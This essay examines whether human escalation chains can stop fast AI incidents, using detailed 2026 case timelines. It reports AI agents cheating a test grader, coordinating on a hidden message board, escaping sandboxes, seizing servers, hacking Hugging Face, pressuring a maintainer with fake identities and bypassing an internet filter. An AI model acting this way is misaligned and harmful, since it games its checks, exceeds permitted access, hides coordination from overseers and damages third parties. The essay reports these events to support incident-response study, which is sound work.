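# Can human chains of command respond in time to fast-moving AI incidents?

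## What has to happen before an AI incident is stopped

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system is doing something dangerous and stopping it before the damage becomes permanent. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They write and run code, log in to services and hand work to one another. The companies that develop agents also use them in large numbers, day and night. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of about 30,000 agents at work inside the company at any one time in August 2026.

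A monitoring program may well flag an agent's behaviour as suspicious at three in the morning and alert the on-call engineer. She may not understand what the agent is doing, or she may understand it but lack permission to stop an expensive training run while the person who has that permission is asleep. The agent keeps working until someone has both the understanding and the authority to stop it.

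### The five steps

Between the first dangerous action and a working stop lie five steps: detecting, recognising, passing the decision up, deciding, and taking effect.

An incident is detected when some signal of trouble appears. At AI companies, other AI models do most of the monitoring. They read records of what agents did and flag whatever looks harmful, and human staff review a tiny share of the flags. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that these monitors review a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. If no faster monitor is running, an agent's actions early in a long session may go unread for a long time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has argued that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days, because their intent shows only in the whole sequence. Monitoring the sequence should catch more problems, but it will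 probably catch some of them later, since part of the pattern has to happen before anyone can see it.

Recognition is the step from receiving an alert to understanding what it means, and it can take far longer than detection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board weeks earlier, but that the leaders who ran the security response of 5 July did not recognize its significance.

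Escalation means passing a decision up to someone with more authority, and the escalation chain is the sequence of people it passes through. Each step requires finding the right person, reaching them, and explaining the incident to someone who has seen none of the evidence, so people at every level have to repeat some of the work of recognising it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found that as of July 2025 companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, an engineer has to judge for herself whether an incident is serious enough to wake a director.

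Deciding means choosing, on incomplete evidence, whether and how to stop the system. A false stop, meaning a halt when there was no real danger, throws away work and may cut off customers, so there is reason to hesitate. Pistillo and colleagues describe an expectation that staff who receive a notification will either quickly dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. They add that a fair share of cases will take substantially longer.

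Then the order has to take effect. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a correct command can fail because something impedes it before it reaches the process, or because the process receives it but does not respond as expected. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a logistics system and the main screen confirms the order. Meanwhile, a second agent, to which the system had delegated some work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. Response time has to be measured until the second agent has stopped too.

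Other writers divide the sequence differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has four steps (detect, understand, decide, intervene). Pistillo and colleagues measure three time lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. In their example, an incident disclosed by OpenAI, the flag came within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. Nearly all of the time went into the last lag. But that lag covers everything from understanding the alert to stopping the run, so readers can't tell from the three numbers alone whether the reviewers were puzzled, waiting for permission, or having technical trouble. This is the reason to count escalation as a separate step. It is the only one of the five that exists purely because the person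 who understands the problem is not the person authorized to act on it.

### The timing condition

Response time is the time from the first dangerous action to the moment the stop takes effect. Time to irreversible harm runs from the same first action to damage that stopping the system no longer undoes. The response succeeds if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{escalate}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{effect}} < T_{\text{irreversible}}$$

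Eurasia Review states almost the same condition in words, but adds that someone has to confirm that the intervention worked. The article also warns against relying on average response times. If a chain of command usually takes 40 minutes to respond but occasionally takes six hours, the six-hour responses are the ones to worry about.

Adding up the steps to get the response time is a slight simplification. Steps can overlap, as when one person calls the director while others are still reading logs, and the response time is then shorter than the sum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that automated limits can act on a warning signal before any human understands it, so the response doesn't have to wait for some steps. Stopping the source after the deadline doesn't remove harmful effects that have already spread into other systems, but it may still prevent further ones.

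An invented example shows how much the speed of the incident matters. Suppose detection takes 10 minutes, recognition 20, escalation 30, deciding 20 and taking effect 10, for a total response time of 90 minutes. Suppose also that harm, measured, for instance, in compromised machines, doubles every $d$ minutes, so that it grows by a factor of $2^{90/d}$ before the stop. Harm then grows eightfold if the doubling time is 30 minutes, but only by about 4 per cent if it is one day. The table shows the effect of cutting any one step to zero.

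| Step removed | Response time | Harm at the stop, doubling every 30 minutes | Harm at the stop, doubling daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 min | 8.0 times the start | 4.4% above the start |
| Detecting or taking effect (10 min) | 80 min | 6.3 times | 3.9% above |
| Recognising or deciding (20 min) | 70 min | 5.0 times | 3.4% above |
| Escalation (30 min) | 60 min | 4.0 times | 2.9% above |

Removing a step of $s$ minutes divides the final harm by $2^{s/d}$, however long the other steps are. Removing escalation halves the harm from the fast incident but reduces the harm from the slow one by only about 1.4 per cent, which seems too small a gain to justify giving up a senior person's judgement.

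If the point of no return is six times the starting harm, the fast incident reaches it in about 78 minutes. The full 90-minute chain would stop it too late, and so would a chain only 10 minutes shorter, but removing any one of the recognition, escalation or decision steps would stop it in time. The slow incident takes 62 hours to reach the same point, so the full chain would stop it with two and a half days to spare. If harm doubled every minute, it would grow about a thousandfold during the 10 minutes of detection alone, and it would hardly matter who had authority after that.

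Whether a 90-minute response is fast enough depends on how quickly the incident unfolds. Among ordinary cyberattacks, ransomware can finish encrypting a victim's files for extortion in under five minutes, while other intruders spread through a network over days, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). The paper also states that human decisions and approvals typically account for most of the total response time. This is a general remark about security teams and may not hold for AI companies.

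The worst outcome of responding too late is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that runs out of control for two hours before its operators easily shut it down meets neither definition. Pistillo and colleagues use the term more broadly and describe this year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, meaning serious events that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost.

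Experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are. One reason for doubt recorded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the belief that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, which assumes that the response finishes in time. Experts also disagree about how quickly control would be lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks that some kinds could develop faster than people can make decisions, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee them. Both could be right, since Gruetzemacher's claim is about the worst cases rather than the usual ones.

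### Who may stop a system, and what stopping means

A stop button solves little by itself. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the harder problem is institutional, because someone has to set rules for who may stop what, and on what evidence.

One possibility is a central authority, meaning one person or body that alone may order a given stop. This could be a chief executive, a safety committee, or a government official or agency. Pistillo and colleagues note that two proposed US laws would grant emergency powers over AI, the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

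Delegated authority is power to order a stop, given in advance to people close to the system, such as the engineer on call, so that escalation adds no time to the response. In Perez's simplest case, the red button beside an escalator, everyone present has this power. Even that can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The riders didn't need permission to stop it, but they either didn't recognize the emergency, didn't decide to act, or didn't think of the button. Perez also describes the opposite error, in which someone presses the button without cause and the sudden halt injures riders.

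A machine can also have the power to halt an AI system. In an automatic stop, it does so when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a human. People still do the recognising and deciding, but in advance, when they write the condition. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop designed to be brief and easy to reset. Gruetzemacher compares it to the trading halts that US rules impose on stock markets during rapid falls.

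Strategists use "escalation" to mean the worsening of a conflict, which can be called "conflict escalation" to avoid confusion with passing a decision up a chain. Gruetzemacher's plan for AI systems that actively work against human control involves both. It borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, with measures that range from isolating one system, through disrupting networks, to shutting down infrastructure, and each step up the ladder needs approval from a higher level of authority. The harshest measures would therefore tend to have the longest chains, which guards against error but takes more time.

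"Stopping" also covers different acts. One is slowing a system by capping the rate at which it can act. In the invented example, a cap that lengthened the doubling time from 30 minutes to an hour would leave harm at 2.8 times its starting level after 90 minutes instead of 8 times, without requiring anyone to respond faster.

Containment cuts a system off from what it could damage, whether or not it is still running. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists typical measures: isolating a machine from the network, revoking access tokens, freezing accounts, and blocking ports. These measures may leave the cause of the incident in place, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the cause brings back the original danger.

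Shutting down a system ends its own processes, but it isn't always the most thorough of these measures. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The piece also reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that halting an agent's processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

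### Four views on where the power should sit

Some people think a central human authority should keep the decision to stop a system, because a stop can cause large losses and someone with an overview should weigh them. Others would let the people nearest the system stop it on their own judgement and explain themselves later. A third group would have a machine stop the system at once and humans review the stop afterwards. A fourth would limit in advance how fast and how far a system can act, so that less depends on anyone's reaction.

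*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this last idea to an agent that writes software. Shutting the agent down after its code has done harm is too late to prevent that harm, so the paper's scheme requires the code to pass a review before it is merged into the shared code base. A slow reviewer then delays the software but does not increase the danger. Some problems will still come to light after a merge. In those cases, the scheme has the company trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build, and quarantine it until someone has checked it again.

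## How fast the AI incidents of 2026 moved, and where the time went

How much time people have to respond depends on the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that ends with a list of events timed to the minute. It had also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings on what the agents did. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, so the account of who at the company knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. All times are in UTC.

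### Three sightings before the break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to have little or no internet access. They could get software from a package server called Artifactory, and because they all shared it, each could see traces of the others. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. On 26 May, agents also found a way to reach the open internet through the server. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI does not report stopping anything in response.

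On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. These findings covered most of what had happened. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

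OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is for hacking, so an agent scanning a network could look like a test going well. The same scan from an accounting program would probably have caused alarm. Whatever the reason, the responders had days to change their minds.

The agents kept control of the server for another eight days, until their own traffic crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, responders looking into the outage found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs of a takeover. They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16. This took under five and a half hours, which is quick for a job of that size. But the response began only because the server crashed, and the takeover might have lasted longer if the agents had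 sent less traffic.

These leaders had missed the significance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days before. The information either didn't reach the leaders or lost its importance on the way. OpenAI made the kind of repairs that suit faulty software. It blocked the vulnerable parts of the server, limited what agents could request from it, and told the vendor about the flaw. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

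### From the restart to the break-in

The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. Roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt server.

The rebuild had erased the old messages, but most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave each other notes. The board that became the main one started that evening, and Wijk and colleagues found that within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had joined and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate because the investigators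 had to reconstruct many of the timestamps and relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

Many of these agents couldn't solve their tasks as set. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI says that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. So the agents looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, they turned to Hugging Face to look for answers. Wijk and colleagues think the stronger motive was to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

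On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Saturday, another attempt got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, including credentials. Within hours, the share of agents active on the board that were working on Hugging Face rose from about a fifth to over 90 per cent. About 700 agents took part in the attack in total.

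The first command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In less than 13 hours, the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own forensic report, puts the time from the first foothold to full control of individual machines at 4 hours and 53 minutes.

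At about 01:30 on 12 July, some nine and a half hours after the first command, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had been coordinating the others. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs. Wijk and colleagues note that two batches with different start times ended together, which counts against a simple time limit as the cause. There is no evidence that anyone stopped the agents in response to the attack. The remaining agents continued, and nearly a day later, at 00:50 on 13 July, they copied Hugging Face's private source code.

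Hugging Face locked the intruder out that Monday. The intruder's last action in the company's records came at 14:14, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company had detected the attack itself, partly with AI tools, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder spread through several clusters "over a weekend". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

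### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the break-in from that announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03. It concerned a different break-in, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of them, running on another internal model, had found keys and code that the earlier agents left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

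OpenAI didn't learn of the connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so each company had held half of the evidence for days.

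OpenAI dates its initial containment to 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. But its list of events shows the first runs stopping on the evening of 19 July, so the responders acted before they understood how serious the incident was. Their colleagues had already understood a good deal on 27 June but advised against acting.

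The table sets the agents' times beside those of the people.

| Who was acting | Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Restart of the tests to internet access | 7 July, about 21:00 | 8 July, 00:06 | About 3 hours |
| Agents | Internet access to first data from a Hugging Face server | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents | First command to administrator-level access across several clusters | 11 July, 16:07 | 12 July | Under 13 hours |
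| OpenAI | First sighting of the message board to server offline | About 26 May | 5 July | About 40 days |
| OpenAI | Network-scan alert to server offline | 27 June | 5 July | 8 days |
| Hugging Face | First data from its server to lock-out | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, by 14:14 | Up to 58 hours |
| OpenAI | First command at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert | 11 July, 16:07 | 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
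| OpenAI | Alert to first stopped runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI | Alert to recognising the link with Hugging Face | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |

### Did the agents outrun the people?

Accounts of the incident often focus on speed. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* opens with a hypothetical in which agents spread "faster than humans can respond". Whether that happened in July depends on which people's response we consider.

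To judge whether people responded in time, we have to decide which harm was irreversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it couldn't get back private data that someone else had copied. The agents' attack intensified sharply at about 06:00 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues describe many of them downloading private datasets around then. The first access to private datasets that OpenAI can confirm was early on 12 July. The deadline for preventing irreversible harm therefore fell somewhere between those two times.

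OpenAI had plenty of time before this deadline, which came two weeks after the network-scan alert and more than three days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. On 19 July, the company stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert, which is about a thirteenth of three days. Even a slow escalation chain, with several levels of approval and a director who had to be woken up, could have finished in time if anyone had started it.

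In June, people received an alert and investigated it, but failed to recognise what it meant. OpenAI reports no alert that prompted a response between the restart and 19 July, so in that period the chain never got as far as recognition. The two failures are probably connected, because if OpenAI had understood the message board in June, it would have had good reason to watch the July tests more closely.

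OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which would have been ample time to respond. But OpenAI made this estimate itself, already knowing what to look for. A page also doesn't guarantee an effective response, since the alert of 27 June reached people too.

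An earlier stop might not have been enough. When OpenAI shut the server down on 5 July, it took the compromised machine offline, cancelled the credentials and deleted the messages, but the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, repaired the same flaws and restarted a few days later, much the same thing could have happened slightly earlier. On 7 July, it lacked a reason to keep the tests switched off. The decision to restart therefore deserves as much attention as the decision to stop, and the only time pressure on it was the company's wish to get on with its work.

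Hugging Face was in a much worse position. It could not see OpenAI's sandboxes and had no message board to examine. Its time to respond effectively began at 04:38 on a Saturday, and private data left its systems between about an hour and a half and a day later, depending on which account of the first copying is right. Its response took up to 58 hours. The agents moved faster than Hugging Face did, and even a chain of command that needed only two hours might have been too slow. For anyone interested in response times, the victim's side of the story is more worrying than the attackers' side, because the victim can't start responding before the attack reaches it. Schneier, Willison and others have mostly told the attackers' side.

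OpenAI's responders also fell behind on the afternoon of 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's cloud services. At 15:59 they gained full control of a host machine, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. By 17:00 they had replaced parts of the test environment with versions they controlled. The responders began stopping runs at 17:37 but did not delete the administrator account until 00:55 the next morning, almost 13 hours after the alert.

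A faster decision would have helped during those hours, but it isn't clear what delayed it. The alert concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later, so some of the time must have gone into working out what was happening. As with the incident that Pistillo and colleagues timed, the published figures don't separate the remaining steps, so the events of 19 July are weak evidence for or against escalation chains.

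### The same intervals in other incidents

A second case from July went better after the alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise in a simulated network 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left the agents' internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

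The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines, according to its *Incident Report*.

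AISI needed only an hour and OpenAI needed five and a half, probably for three reasons. The people who reviewed AISI's alert had also run the test, so they knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. They had 122 runs to deal with instead of tens of thousands. They also found malicious code in a stranger's software project, which was hard to mistake for part of a simulated exercise, whereas OpenAI's staff on 27 June were looking at activity inside their own network.

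But AISI's one-hour response began after about three days in which nobody at the institute had noticed anything. The institute acknowledges that general monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The damage stayed small in the meantime because a human maintainer refused the code. If the maintainer had approved it on 26 July, AISI's response would have begun two days too late. AISI describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow.

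Detection took longer still at Anthropic. During cybersecurity tests, its models reached the open internet and gained access to three real organisations without permission, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April and Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The April and July dates mean that Anthropic took at most three to four months to discover the earliest breach, and part of that time may have gone into investigating and preparing the announcement.

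In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much broader pause, covering other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts it as OpenAI's second pause in training its most capable models since July. If Press Trust of India has the cause right, OpenAI made the two decisions separately, several days apart, and the second was less urgent because the affected run had already been stopped.

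Pistillo and colleagues timed an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring was at its quickest. Comparing it with the July cases shows that one half of the response varies more than the other.

| Case | First dangerous action to alert | Alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July, counted from internet access on 8 July | 11 days 12 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stopped runs |
| AISI's test runs | About 3 days | Under 1 hour |
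| OpenAI's run as timed by Pistillo and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | About 2½ hours |

The slowest alert took more than a thousand times as long as the fastest, while the time from alert to stop varied only about sixfold. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but in July a company would have saved far more time by noticing earlier than by deciding faster. This no longer holds when detection takes only 15 minutes, as in the third case.

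Many of these events also fell on weekends. The network-scan alert came on Saturday 27 June, and the package server crashed on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. AISI's agents first misbehaved on a Saturday, and 20 September was a Sunday. This may be partly chance, but most supervisors are off at weekends while their agents keep working, and escalation takes longer when many of the people in the chain are away.

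### Near misses, false alarms and unknown cases

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, so this near miss has no response time to measure, but it indicates how short the time to irreversible harm can be. Such a script can send a confidential email in a moment, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

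Outages that had nothing to do with AI agents also caused a scare in November. They hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though he also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at the bank, and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. One of the two bills mentioned earlier would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI. People can mistake ordinary failures for AI incidents, and an official far from the machines has to rely on what others tell him.

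Nearly all the cases with published times come from tests or training, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters it applies for customers, and AISI ran its tests with the developers' cyber filters disabled. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. Ordinary use may therefore produce fewer such incidents, but people would not necessarily stop them faster. In a test, the organisation that notices the problem usually also controls the agents and can switch them off, as AISI did. Hugging Face didn't control the agents, so it could only shut them out of its own systems.

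The agents in these cases were also only trying to pass a test, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic grader. They crashed a server, scanned a network and wrote out their plans in plain language. More careful agents would probably take longer to detect.

The known cases are also a small and biased sample. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, an article on a small trade site, reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity and that 50 petabytes of data are under review. Many of the incidents may turn out to be trivial. But companies can time only the incidents they have found, and they found several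 of those described here because of a crash or odd network traffic. Incidents that left no such trace would have gone on for longer, so the detection times in the table are more likely to be too short than too long.

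## The case for keeping the decision with a central human authority

A central authority could connect warning signs that different teams see separately. By 5 July, three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of what the agents were doing: one in May, one after the network scan in June, and one after the server crash. As far as OpenAI reports, nobody had put the three together. A person or committee that received all such reports might notice that strange notes in one team's training run and a network scan in another team's test had the same cause. A central authority can also weigh a stop against the harm it would cause elsewhere, and people can hold it to account.

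### What a centre can see and weigh

OpenAI similarly explains in its technical report that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising the problem may take specialists from several teams. An agent that scans a network to cheat on a test is a security problem to one team and a training problem to another, and each may assume the other is dealing with it.

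OpenAI is therefore centralising its incident response. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report up the chain, with a set response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who approves a restart would fill a gap, since OpenAI doesn't say who approved the one on 7 July.

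The later part of the July response shows why someone needs to weigh how a shutdown affects the whole company. On 20 July, OpenAI cut its research environment off from the package server and, at first, blocked all outbound network access for agents there. By 23 July it had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. These orders must have interrupted much work unrelated to ExploitGym. An engineer on call for one test can't easily judge whether that disruption is justified. She might hesitate, or she might give the order without realising how many other teams depend on the server. Even the company's central view was incomplete, because on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model.

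A central authority also makes it easier to hold someone accountable, even if it is slower to decide. Microsoft, in its advice on responding to AI incidents, insists that "Someone must be in command." The commander combines what the specialists report and doesn't have to be the best technician, so long as everyone knows who decides. Afterwards, other people can ask the commander to explain the decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the board review the company's safety work. If dozens of engineers share the power to stop a system and none of them uses it, it is harder to say who was responsible.

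### What a government would need

Somani and colleagues found gaps in companies' plans. To fill them, they want developers to write definite escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. They want governments to agree with developers on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, track large computing resources, and consider making companies report incidents. They also recommend legal protection for employees who report problems. This protection is particularly important for a central authority because it knows only what people below it pass on. If a manager wrongly dismisses an alert, the employee needs another way to reach the authority.

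These measures would help a centre find out about an incident. A second group at RAND has explored what officials might do next. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 players played senior officials advising the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through networks around the world.

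The players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This supports central authority, since few people would want an engineer or a junior officer to settle a question that could lead to a conflict with China. But the players also concluded that they couldn't have responded well. The government could see little of what the agents were doing and would have needed information from the owners of the affected networks. It had no quick way to analyse an AI model and no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Smith and colleagues set the pace of events themselves, so the exercises don't show how long a real committee would take.

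Governments have begun to plan for this role. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) has urged the federal government to strengthen its ability to detect AI risks and contain serious incidents, and the two bills mentioned earlier would name the official in charge.

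### The nuclear model

The United States already has a central authority for one very fast decision, the launch of nuclear weapons. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that the system has to satisfy two demands, which he calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might be tempted to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorisation.

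Measures that guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons tend to make authorized use less certain, and vice versa. During the later Cold War, weapons kept near possible battlefields had electronic locks called permissive action links, which made them useless to anyone without the code. Such a lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer whose code hasn't arrived. Giving more people the power to launch makes a response more certain but raises the risk that someone confused in battle will use a weapon.

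In the United States, the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and doesn't need anyone's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, when he was the country's most senior officer, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command for a launch. Many people handle the warning on its way up, but only one has to approve the response. A company in which a team leader, a director and a vice-president must each agree to a stop has a slower kind of chain, even if it has fewer people in it.

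Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the U.S. nuclear launch decision process would run if Russia fired missiles from its own territory. The table matches the timeline in his paper, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), to the five steps of a response.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust | Detecting |
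| By 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under threat | Recognising |
| 4 to 10 | Officers notify the president, connect the advisers they can reach, and explain the options | Escalation |
| 10 to 17½ | The president deliberates and chooses, while ground radars confirm the attack | Deciding |
| 17½ to 22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and launch crews verify it | Taking effect |
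| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Taking effect |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States | Deadline |

The last missiles leave at minute 27, at most three minutes before the first warheads land. The president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts allow less than 10 minutes, and the NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, cites at most 12. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, so this timeline would be too slow for them.

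The timeline shows roughly how much time central authority takes. Bringing the decision to the president and letting the president make it takes 13½ minutes, from the warning teams' report at minute 4 to the president's choice at minute 17½, which is half of the 27 minutes available. Central authority doesn't account for all of that delay, because the radars don't confirm the attack until minutes 10 to 15, and a crew that fired at minute 4 would be acting on the satellites alone. The delay allows for a second source of evidence and a decision by an elected civilian, and keeping the decision with the president makes it much less likely that someone lower down starts a nuclear war.

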